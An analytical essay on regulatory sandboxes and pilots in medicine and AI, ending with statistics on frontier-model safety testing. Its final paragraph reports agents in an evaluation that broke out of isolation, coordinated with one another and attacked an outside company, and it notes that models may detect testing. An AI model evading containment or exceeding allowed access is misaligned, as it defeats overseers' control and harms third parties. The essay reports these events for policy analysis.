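The study was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new staff's complication rate exceeded the doctors' by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance, in this case 2 percentage points. Complications occurred in 0.9 per cent of the doctors' patients and 1.8 per cent of the new staff's. With groups this large, the true gap was unlikely to be more than about 1.3 points, which was within the margin.

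An opponent could point out that the complication rate was twice the doctors' rate, and that the margin would have allowed a rate three times as high. A supporter could reply that the difference came to about nine extra complications per 1,000 patients, and that some of those patients might otherwise have waited longer or travelled further to see a doctor. The staff were also new to the procedure, so inexperience may explain part of the gap. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups themselves may have differed. Fixing the margin beforehand stopped either side from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but it could not settle how much extra risk was acceptable.

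A new law, AB 154, opened the procedure to all three professions statewide on 1 January 2014. ANSIRH, the research group that conducted the study, says the law was based on it. The Center for American Progress also credits coalition building and advocacy. The legislature had already widened access in 2002, so it was not hostile to the pilot's supporters. It's hard to tell whether the law would have passed without the study.

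The pilot's influence is easier to see in the law's training requirements. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a recent bill, AB 1973, the required training was first established in project 171, though lawmakers have since added more flexible ways to qualify. The people who ran the pilot had therefore already done much of the practical work needed for a new licence. American city governments often failed to arrange such work after successful trials of new letters.

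AB 154 still required a doctor to oversee the work. In CalMatters' *California can improve access to abortion by easing rules on physician oversight* (2022), a nurse practitioner who was the first in the state to train legally for the procedure called the law a huge step forward but described the oversight requirement as a barrier. A clinic that could not find a doctor would gain little from hiring someone who had to work under one. The requirement resembles Utah's rule that its licensed paralegals use only official forms. Both states let newcomers in but limit how far they can replace incumbents.

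California removed much of this barrier after the US Supreme Court ended constitutional protection for abortion in 2022 and Californian clinics expected more patients. That year, nurse practitioners and nurse-midwives with the necessary training gained the right to perform abortions without a doctor present, and a later law gave physician assistants the same right, according to KFF Health News' *California Pushes to Expand the Universe of Abortion Care Providers*. AB 1973 would also let all three professions use techniques other than aspiration. Project 171 provides less support for that change because its training covered only aspiration.

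The rule has lasted more than twelve years, and the legislature has tended to widen it. Doctors probably lost little, because they were in short supply, according to the nurse practitioner's commentary, and the law guaranteed them a supervisory role in the early years. A new profession that competed with doctors for well-paid work, in a place with plenty of doctors, would be a harder test of whether such a rule lasts.

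### Certifying the developer instead of the product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally judges products one at a time, but a company that makes medical software may want to release updates every few weeks. In 2017 the agency began a pilot with nine companies to find out whether it could certify a company and its internal processes instead of each product, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022).

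FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes how this "precertification" would work. If a company made an app that detects irregular heartbeats, the FDA would first examine how well the company designs, tests and corrects its software. If the company passed and then developed a new app, the FDA would decide whether that app needed review before going on sale. Any review would be shorter than usual because the agency would already know how the company worked. After launch, the FDA would use data from real patients to check that the app was still safe and effective.

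The FDA ended its Software Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022. Its final report concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new regulatory framework, but creating one would require federal legislation (Nelson Mullins, *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*). An expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the legal authority (RAPS, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*).

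Incumbents do not seem to have blocked this change. RAPS reports wide praise for the idea, and established companies had reason to like it, because their long records would help them earn the FDA's trust more easily than start-ups could. The problem was that the agency had designed a programme it could not lawfully adopt. Congress had avoided this problem with Medicare's innovation centre by settling the question of authority in advance.

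The FDA could still have used the pilot to persuade Congress, but legislators would presumably have wanted to know whether certified companies make safer products, and a pilot with nine companies could hardly have shown that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one product in 50 has a dangerous fault under the ordinary system, and that certification doubles this to one in 25. If each of the nine companies launched three products, there would be a one-in-three chance that none of the 27 had such a fault, and the pilot would then show no sign of the doubled risk.

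Jones (2022) complained in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that the final report contained no key findings, although the FDA had identified 250 measures of performance. This is one engineer's complaint, not an evaluation, and the list of measures could help someone design a better test. But Congress cannot tell from the list which measures predict harm to patients.

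An agency can have good reason to test something it cannot yet adopt, because a legislature may want evidence before it grants the power. California's researchers tested a role that only the legislature could make permanent, but they had a specific change to propose and allies who campaigned for it. The FDA, by contrast, would have needed Congress to accept a new way of regulating a whole class of products.

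### What Britain's AI Airlock tests

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) faces a similar problem with software that changes. Since April 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. The MHRA announced that four companies took part in the pilot phase: Philips, Newton's Tree, OncoFlow and Automedica. A fifth, Lenus Health, withdrew, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*. One of the products suggested treatments and gave no answer when it had too little information. The agency wanted to know whether drawing answers from a verified set of medical sources made such a product easier to regulate.

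MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the second phase, which took in seven more products from 51 applications. Four took part only in workshops, where developers, clinicians, patients and regulators discussed hypothetical situations. The other three also had about five months of testing with data. Even the "real-world" tests used old or synthetic records and had no effect on anyone's care.

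The Airlock therefore suspends no rules. It can show where existing rules are unclear without putting patients at risk, but not how changing a rule would affect patients.

One question was when software becomes a medical device, which brings it under the MHRA's rules. TORTUS, a product in the second phase, listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Transcription alone is clerical work, but if the software also suggests a diagnosis, it may influence the treatment. The MHRA found that products built on large language models can do things outside their stated purpose unless developers actively restrict them, and concluded that a disclaimer is not enough to keep a product out of regulation.

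The agency also found that users can check a system's output less carefully over time when it is usually right. This matters for any rule that relies on a person's approval, including the one in Tiller's case. An adviser who has agreed with the software 500 times in a row may barely read the next recommendation. A short test would not reveal this because the users are still new to the product.

Another question was how to approve changes in advance. Suppose an app that detects skin cancer performs worse on dark skin, and its developer wants to retrain it. If the change is significant, the product may need a new certificate from an approved body, a private organisation that checks devices against the rules. Under a predetermined change control plan, the developer would describe the change beforehand and the tests the updated app must pass. Once an approved body had accepted the plan, the developer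 could make the change without the delay of having the whole product certified again.

DeepX AI, which makes dermatology software, explored this kind of correction in the Airlock. Retraining can improve the results for one group of patients while worsening them for another, and it is hard to decide how large a fall in performance should stop an update. Suppose an app's detection rate drops from 90 to 89.8 per cent, measured on 200,000 cancers before the update and 200,000 after it. That drop is statistically significant, but few doctors would consider it important. Among patients with dark skin, the app might find 36 of 40 cancers before the update and 32 of 40 afterwards. That fall could be due to chance, but it would be very serious if it were real. The MHRA therefore recommends choosing thresholds for clinical as well as statistical reasons.

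The report ends with 31 recommendations. Thirteen are for the MHRA, and only one of these is an explicit request for new legislation, to give change control plans a statutory basis. Most of the others are requests for clearer guidance. Another ten recommendations are for manufacturers, such as planning a product's monitoring before selling it.

Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants liked the programme and trusted the people running it. Their most consistent concern was that it should lead to clearer guidance and policy changes. Some found the workshops too theoretical or dominated by people with more regulatory expertise. The MHRA accepts the main criticism and calls turning the findings into "durable regulatory change" one of the defining challenges of the third phase. The government is funding that phase for three years from April 2026, at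 £1.2 million a year, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

### Which British rules have changed since

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would give change control plans a legal basis. The regulations are due for adoption in December 2026 and would come into force in June 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026).

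This idea is unlikely to have come from the Airlock, which opened in April 2024. The British, American and Canadian regulators had already published joint principles for such plans by late 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023). The draft regulations also appeared a month before the report that recommended them. Their drafters may well have heard about the Airlock's work before then, since they and the Airlock belonged to the same agency. The Airlock could also have more influence on the forthcoming guidance on how to write a plan, because its examples would be useful there.

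The case for a link is stronger with AI note-takers. On 29 July 2026, weeks after the Airlock report, the MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which explains when such a product counts as a medical device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a product does not count under the present rules if it is intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. TORTUS had brought a very similar question to the Airlock.

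The similar subject and the timing make some influence plausible. But British hospitals and clinics were already using voice tools to save clinicians' time, so the agency would probably have had to clarify their status anyway. A reference to TORTUS's test results in the agency's papers would be better evidence than the timing. Whatever its origin, the guidance is open to every manufacturer, which puts it on the third rung of the ladder of outcomes.

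Larger changes may follow. A National Commission, which the MHRA set up in 2025, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations in September 2026. Under one of them, the health service would at first use a new AI model under close supervision, and the model would get fuller authorisation if it performed well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The Commission also wants regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use and to make more use of sandboxes.

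These staged authorisations would build something like a temporary permit into the permanent system. Regulators would learn from real patients, which the Airlock does not let them do. They would also need the staff and the will to withdraw a badly performing product even after hospitals had come to depend on it. The Airlock shared its findings with the Commission, but it was one of many contributors, and the government has not yet formally responded.

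Even a well-written British rule may reach only part of the market. In October 2026 the government confirmed that it would accept devices with the European Union's CE mark indefinitely, and more than 90 per cent of devices registered in Great Britain already carry the mark, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Announces Indefinite Recognition Of EU CE Marks For Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that relies on the CE mark must still follow European rules when it changes its software, so a British change control plan may save it little work. The plans would also do little for the many developers who place their own software in the lowest risk class, because those products have no certificate from an approved body to renew. The new provision could therefore be general and permanent but fail the test of use in practice, at least at first.

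### Why the outcomes differed

| Pilot | Ordinary rule suspended? | Who could make the permanent rule | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, telemedicine | No, the sandbox added conditions | The ministry, under a new Act | Permanent licence |
| California, project 171 | Yes, the limit to doctors | The state legislature | Statute, later widened |
| US, precertification | No authority to replace product review | Congress | No new framework from the pilot |
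| Britain, AI Airlock | No | The MHRA for guidance, ministers and Parliament for regulations | Some guidance, regulations in draft |

Singapore had the simplest path because the ministry that ran the sandbox was also preparing the licence. The fact that it adopted the rule is therefore weak evidence that pilots persuade governments, as with the Chinese experiments. California shows that a pilot can lead to a rule change even when the people running it have no power over the rule, but the process took about nine years from application to law and required allies outside the pilot.

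Tromp's comparison suggests another possible explanation, the breadth of a sandbox's subject. Singapore's sandbox covered only telemedicine and informed legislation, while two broader British sandboxes, run by the care quality and data protection regulators, produced inspection frameworks and guidance. It is easier to draft a rule for one service than for a mixture of diagnostic tools, chatbots and data projects. However, the Singaporean ministry had more say over legislation than either British regulator, so three cases cannot separate the effect of a narrow subject from that of authority. The Airlock's second phase concentrated on three questions, which may help the MHRA write more specific guidance.

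None of these pilots threatened a powerful group with large losses. Singapore's clinics could offer telemedicine themselves, and Californian doctors kept their supervisory role for years. The gradualists' theory fits both cases, but the pilots did not test it where it matters most, against a profession defending its main source of income. The FDA's experience shows that a popular reform can fail even without determined opponents.

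Britain may provide a harder test because approved bodies there earn money by certifying devices. Change control plans would give them new documents to review but reduce the number of full recertifications. Proposed amendments to the Health Bill would also let ministers create a system of MHRA device licensing that could replace the approved bodies, according to Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill*. Representatives of the approved bodies sit on the Airlock's expert committee. They know certification well, but they also have a reason to prefer reforms that keep approved bodies in the system.

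Outside shocks mostly sped up changes that were already under way. The pandemic gave Singapore's doctors a reason to use telemedicine while the ministry was preparing the licence. It also came during the FDA's pilot, but did not give the agency the legal power it lacked. By the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, trained nurse practitioners and midwives in California had been able to perform the procedure lawfully for eight years, so the legislature could respond by removing a restriction from an existing role.

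## Sandboxes for AI products in Europe, Britain and the United States

Each of the medical pilots dealt with one service or one type of product. A general AI sandbox may involve rules on hiring, lending, medicine and privacy in the same year, and a different authority usually controls each. The EU, Britain, the US Congress and several American states have passed or proposed laws for such sandboxes. Most of these laws mention using the results to revise the rules, but none requires anyone to change a rule after a successful test.

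### What a firm gets under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other states. In a sandbox, a firm and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a product before it goes on sale. Firms don't have to use one, and systems that are not high-risk are also eligible (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026).

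The Act's requirements still apply inside the sandbox. But if the firm follows the plan and acts in good faith on the authority's guidance, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the body that enforces them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. This protection resembles the FCA's no enforcement action letters, except that it is in legislation, so a regulator cannot withdraw it by changing its policy. The firm remains liable for any harm to other people, and the authority can stop a test that poses serious risks.

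At the end of the sandbox, the firm receives written proof of what it did and an exit report. The bodies that check high-risk products must take these documents "positively into account", which should speed up their work. But the documents do not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for its product's compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. The firm must still go through the ordinary procedure before selling a high-risk product.

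Article 59 comes closest to a waiver. It lets a participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the AI system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health or transport and anonymised data would not be good enough. The participant must delete the data when its participation ends or the agreed storage period runs out. South Korea first gave a similar permission to companies in its sandbox, then passed a law that lets companies outside it apply too. The EU's permission has no expiry date but applies only inside a sandbox.

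### How a test could lead to a revised Act

One of the stated aims of the EU's sandboxes is "evidence-based regulatory learning". Article 57(16) of the AI Act requires national authorities to report every year on their sandboxes' results, including incidents and lessons. Where relevant, they must also recommend changes to the Act and to the more detailed rules made under it.

Suppose a Spanish firm tests software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires such software to keep a log of its operation. In the test, nobody can find mistakes in the full log, but people find most of them in a one-page record of each decision. The Spanish authority can put this finding in its annual report and recommend a simpler requirement. The European Commission must take the report into account "where appropriate", but it does not have to propose an amendment. If it does, the European Parliament and the member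 states' governments still have to agree. The Commission can, however, change the Act's list of high-risk uses itself unless Parliament or the governments object.

National authorities must report, but the institutions that could change the rule don't have to act. This still goes further than the FCA's procedure did, because the authorities must publish the annual reports, or summaries of them, online. A firm that never joined a sandbox can then see which rules caused problems and cite the findings.

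How much outsiders learn will depend on how detailed the published results are. The authority may publish an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the European Commission's draft rules on running the sandboxes balance sharing results against confidentiality. A summary that omits the error rates would not help anyone judge whether the one-page record should replace the log. CybeRights, in a policy note for the authorities, argues that sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if the authorities deliberately design them for learning.

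The EU has some of what experimentalists want, because many countries will run sandboxes under one law and report to the same institutions. But it has no penalty default, so if the Commission ignores a recommendation, the old rule stays in force.

### Few sandboxes and a later deadline

In August 2025 only Spain was operating a sandbox, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems.

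EU countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox under the AI Act. Six days before that date, an amendment in the Digital Omnibus package came into force and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Commission had also been slow to settle the common rules for running sandboxes. These were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026).

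The Act leaves much of the work to each country. In Poland, the president signed the necessary law in July 2026, and a deputy minister promised a sandbox within three or four months, according to XYZ's *Kolejne ramy prawne dla AI*. A new commission would run the sandbox, but parliament was not due to choose its head until October, with the other members to follow in November.

The amendment also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The delay could let the authorities find bad rules before firms spend money complying with them, but many will be too late. The Act makes a sandbox's first annual report due a year after it opens, so a country that waits until the new deadline to open one will report in August 2028, when the last of these duties take effect. Firms may also see little point in testing against duties that do not yet apply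 to them.

The amendment is the largest revision of the Act so far. Sandbox tests can't have contributed much to it, because so few had taken place. Complaints from industry and governments can lead to changes in a law sooner than annual reports can.

The amendment lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, run its own sandbox for certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This may shorten the path from test to rule, because the Commission also drafts proposals to amend the Act and could base them on tests it had observed itself. But companies that make general-purpose models are among the largest in the industry, and an office that learned mainly from them would risk the capture that Allen described. The amendment gives some smaller firms priority access, which may reduce that risk.

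### Could national sandboxes simplify EU law?

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation in which the member states' governments would endorse common principles for sandboxes. It would apply to fields where EU law does not already provide for sandboxes, so it would not replace the AI Act's scheme. Although a Recommendation is not legally binding, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt at "bottom-up regulatory simplification".

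The Commission's description of sandboxes, as reproduced by Europalov, gives this reading some support, because the Commission expects them to show authorities how rules may need to be reviewed. At present, a Dutch regulator that finds an EU reporting duty pointless may conclude that the problem is limited to Dutch firms. If regulators in five countries recorded their tests in the same form and all found the same duty pointless, the Commission would have a much better reason to repeal it. The pressure to simplify would then come from the regulators who apply the rules, and they could point to the exact provision.

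This chain has a gap because a national regulator generally cannot suspend EU law, just as the FCA could not in 2015. It can observe that the reporting duty takes a firm 200 hours a year, but not what happens to customers when the firm stops reporting. The most convincing evidence for repeal would therefore be missing unless the EU law allowed exemptions for tests.

The other weakness is that firms and regulators will mostly report expensive rules. A rule's benefits are harder to notice because they consist largely of accidents and frauds that did not happen. If the common form covered only obstacles, the Commission would receive a long list of rules to cut and little information about which ones were worth their cost. The Commission could ask regulators to record what each rule is meant to prevent and how the test checked for it.

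### Britain's two AI Growth Labs

The British government uses the name "AI Growth Lab" for two different schemes. It launched one of them, an advisory scheme, in 2026, starting with legal services. Four bodies, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the data protection regulator, help firms understand how existing rules apply to their AI products. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, legal requirements stay the same and taking part does not count as approval. The AI Airlock also suspends no rules.

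The advisory lab could still lead to some rule changes, because one of its tasks is to find unintended barriers in the regulators' own rules. Its members include the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can rewrite its rules, and the Legal Services Board, which must approve the changes. If several firms found that a rule about supervising staff made no sense for software, these two bodies could amend it, but they could not change an Act of Parliament.

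The second version would suspend the law itself, and the government plans to create the power to do this in a Regulating for Growth Bill. The government's *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect* (2026) sets out the procedure. The government identifies a law that blocks a product, then legislates to set up a sandbox in which that law is suspended or modified. Firms apply, then test their products on the live market for a limited time. The government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to seek a permanent change.

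The FCA's chart of its sandbox had no such step, so this is an improvement. The guidance says that the government "can lay legislation" if a test shows the approach is safe, effective and beneficial, but it neither requires ministers to do so nor sets a deadline for their decision.

The word "lay" suggests secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers from an earlier Act. Parliament can normally approve or reject such legislation but not amend it. This would be much quicker than passing a new Act and would avoid the long wait that kept South Korea's home-sharing businesses on temporary exemptions. It would also give Parliament less control over which protections are removed. Ministers have answered that the Bill "is not about deregulation" and that the powers will come with safeguards, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026).

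In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentary on the Bill, Long Finance gives it a reasonably good chance of helping rules adapt faster but doubts that it can make sandbox changes permanent quickly. It is also sceptical about the Bill's other main tool, a stronger duty on regulators to consider economic growth. Former heads of two British regulators had told the commentator that they already had so many duties that they could justify almost any decision by citing one. If so, a stronger growth duty will not make a reluctant regulator support a rule change after a successful test.

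The government announced the Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Products* (2026) still described it as forthcoming in late July, and in September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised powers to help firms test and scale technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)). A firm whose product was illegal therefore had only the advisory lab, which could explain the legal barrier but not remove it.

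### A federal waiver for American AI firms

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let a company that develops or uses AI ask the White House's science and technology office for relief from a federal rule. The company would have to explain its product's benefits and how it would control the risks, and the agency responsible for the rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

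Permanent change would depend on Congress. The White House office would report on the waivers and recommend which rules to amend or repeal. As in the EU, the officials running the scheme would have to report, but the legislature could ignore them.

Cruz argued that AI developers need room to test products that older rules did not foresee, and that the United States would otherwise lose ground to China. He said participants would still be responsible for any harm they caused. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress in September 2026, objects that the bill uses innovation as cover and would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

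That objection has some force because the term "AI" is broad. Suppose a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers gets a waiver from a rule requiring it to explain each refusal, and its test goes well because it double-checks refusals while regulators are watching. If Congress then repealed the rule, lenders that use no AI and check nothing would also stop explaining refusals, even though the test would provide very little evidence about them. Congress could avoid this by changing the rule only for lenders that adopt the same safeguards. Requiring any recommended repeal to match the conditions of the test would answer much of the criticism without ending the scheme.

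The ten-year limit on waivers would give a company time to recover its investment, but many AI products do not last that long. A company that can keep renewing its waiver for ten years has little reason to press Congress for a general rule.

### Utah's agreements

Several American states have their own schemes. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, which may lower the penalties for breaking a rule, give the company time to correct a breach, or waive the rule. Under the 2024 law, an agreement lasts up to a year and the office can extend it once. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) reports that officials meanwhile study which rules the state might need.

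One statute has followed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office signed its first agreement in late 2024 with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. In spring 2025 Utah passed HB 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, restricts the sale of users' data, and gives companies a defence against some claims if they adopt and file a safety policy. These provisions apply to every supplier, so they are a general rule.

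It did so within months of the agreement, which left little time for test results. The office had been studying mental health chatbots more widely and consulting people in the field. Negotiating with ElizaChat may have shown officials which safeguards a company could accept, much as the South Korean exemptions gave officials practice in setting conditions. The case is better evidence for the value of the office's research than for that of testing.

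### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah's most disputed agreement is with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to do this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

A patient confirms that they are in Utah, chooses a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and answers questions about their health. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines, excludes painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder, and charges patients $4 per renewal. The AI may not change a treatment or start a new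 one.

In the pilot's first stage, doctors review every AI recommendation for the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI is supposed to handle the class alone. The early results therefore show how often doctors agreed with the AI, not how patients fared without a doctor's review.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes five months of results that Utah published. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. The AI referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious in 31 per cent of them.

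Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and a doctor would want to know more about 65 of them. Once doctors stopped reviewing, those 65 patients would get their medicine without the extra check, though many of them may have been fine without it. The AI would also send about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce that number, which seems sensible, because an unneeded referral mostly just takes time.

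The doctors based their judgement on information the AI had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the medicine caused it. If the AI never prompts the patient to mention the rash, the reviewing doctor will not know about it and may well agree with the renewal. Britain's AI Airlock found that people check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Utah could test for both problems by having a separate doctor interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

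The threshold of 250 is also low for detecting rare dangers. If the AI made a serious mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing none in 250 renewals. Over 100,000 renewals, the same rate would mean about 100 such mistakes. That might still be better than the present system, because doctors make mistakes too and patients come to harm when they run out of medicine. To find out, the pilot would need a comparison group and a margin fixed in advance, as California's abortion study had.

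### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and that doctors use prescription renewals to adjust doses and look for side effects. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. In July the board still wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The head of the American Medical Association has warned that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and doctors.

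Doctors have income at stake as well as their patients' safety. Renewals make up about 80 per cent of prescription activity, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history*, and some require a paid appointment. But many doctors might be glad to lose the paperwork, and the objections about missed symptoms are reasonable regardless of who makes them.

Utah prevented the medical board from blocking the pilot by placing the decision in a separate office. But the board found out about the agreement late, so its support for a permanent scheme will be harder to win. Such a scheme would need somebody to investigate complaints and withdraw permission from unsafe systems, and the board has the most experience of doing that.

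Michelle Mello of Stanford University raised two further problems, according to TechTarget. First, the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, but insurance helps an injured patient only if somebody is clearly liable. Second, she warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it faced at first. A general rule based on the pilot would need to specify which changes require a new test. Change control plans are meant to solve the same problem for medical devices in Britain.

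Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has called for a licensing framework for AI that does clinical work. In effect, that would turn Doctronic's waiver into a pilot licence. Utah would set common standards, and any company whose system met them could renew prescriptions. Doctronic has been talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, but negotiating with each state is slow, so it is considering a national route and has a reason to want general rules.

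Even a general Utah statute with no expiry date might not protect a company's business, because the state cannot change federal law and the FDA could still decide to regulate such systems. In January the agency said the issue was outside its remit. A former FDA chief counsel told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the states or might eventually require authorisation.

### The schemes compared

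Texas has had a similar programme since January 2026. Its AI law lets companies test products, normally for up to three years, without state licences they would otherwise need. The department that runs the programme must report to the legislature every year and recommend changes to the law, but legislators again decide whether to adopt them.

| Scheme | Rule lifted | Duration | Publication of results | Who can amend the rule | Changes that followed |
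|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines suspended, some data reuse allowed | Set in each plan | Annual reports, exit reports only by consent | EU institutions | None known from tests |
| AI Growth Lab, advisory | None | Not fixed in law | Not required by law | Regulators, for their own rules | None known |
| AI Growth Lab, with new powers | Any law the sandbox names | Limited, length not set | Promised | Ministers, with Parliament | None, powers still planned in September 2026 |
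| SANDBOX Act | Federal rules | Two years, up to ten | Reports to Congress | Congress or the agency | None, a bill |
| Utah | State rules | One year, one extension | Five months of Doctronic results | State legislature | Chatbot law of 2025 |
| Texas | Some state licences and rules | Up to three years | Annual report to legislators | State legislature | None known |

Utah has published the most informative results, including figures that its critics can use. It published them during the pilot, when the state could still change the questions or delay the next stage. The EU's annual reports will cover more products but may appear years after the tests they describe.

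Britain could most easily add a duty to decide, because ministers are still seeking the powers to set up sandboxes. The instrument that sets up each sandbox could require a published decision within, say, six months of the evaluation. Ministers could still refuse, but they would have to explain why to firms and consumers who had seen the same results.

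## What pilots could and could not settle for frontier AI

The FCA could limit Tiller's test to 300 customers and learn about a newcomer whose failure would have affected few people. By contrast, frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from a handful of very large companies. Six companies signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. The companies in a pilot would therefore also be the incumbents that a general rule would mostly affect.

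### Lifting duties and adding them

Some pilots would lift duties from these companies, as the proposed SANDBOX Act would by waiving federal rules. The sceptics' worries are stronger here because a waiver for a frontier developer strengthens a company that already leads, whereas one for Tiller helps a small firm challenge larger ones. The regulator would also have few other firms to learn from, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

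Most of the recent proposals would add duties, such as outside audits, evaluators placed inside the company, or government tests before release. As with Singapore's telemedicine providers, a company that bears an extra duty gains if its rivals have to bear it too. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois bill requiring yearly outside audits. This incentive may be part of the reason, though they may also have thought the audits were a good idea, or preferred a mild law to a stricter one later.

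Incumbents may support a rule because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. There is less reason to suspect this with the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), because its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

A company can leave a voluntary scheme once the duties it adds become burdensome, as doctors and hospitals could leave Medicare's payment models. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge became harder to keep as rivals caught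 up, because a company that pauses alone mostly gives its competitors time.

Some restraint remained after the pledge was dropped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But outsiders could no longer rely on a pause. A company's own policy also fails two of the durability tests, since it binds only that company and may not outlast the managers who wrote it.

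### What a thousand clean trials rule out

Before lifting a duty, a regulator would want to know that serious harm is very rare without it. Suppose the regulator runs a model through *n* independent trials and sees no serious event. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. A thousand clean trials therefore exclude only rates above about 0.3 per cent.

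If people gave the model 10 million comparable tasks a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 serious events daily. To rule out rates above one in a million, the regulator would need 3 million trials without a serious event.

Trials of a single model are also not independent. The thousand trials might consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times each. If the model handled a given task the same way every time, the repeats would add nothing and the bound would be 3/50, or 6 per cent. In practice the bound would fall between the two figures. Every trial uses the same model, so none will reveal a flaw that appears only in situations the tests leave out. Real use may be such a situation if the model can detect testing.

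The assumption that trials are independent can be badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because the agents had communicated, it would have been a serious mistake to count them as 1,200 separate trials.

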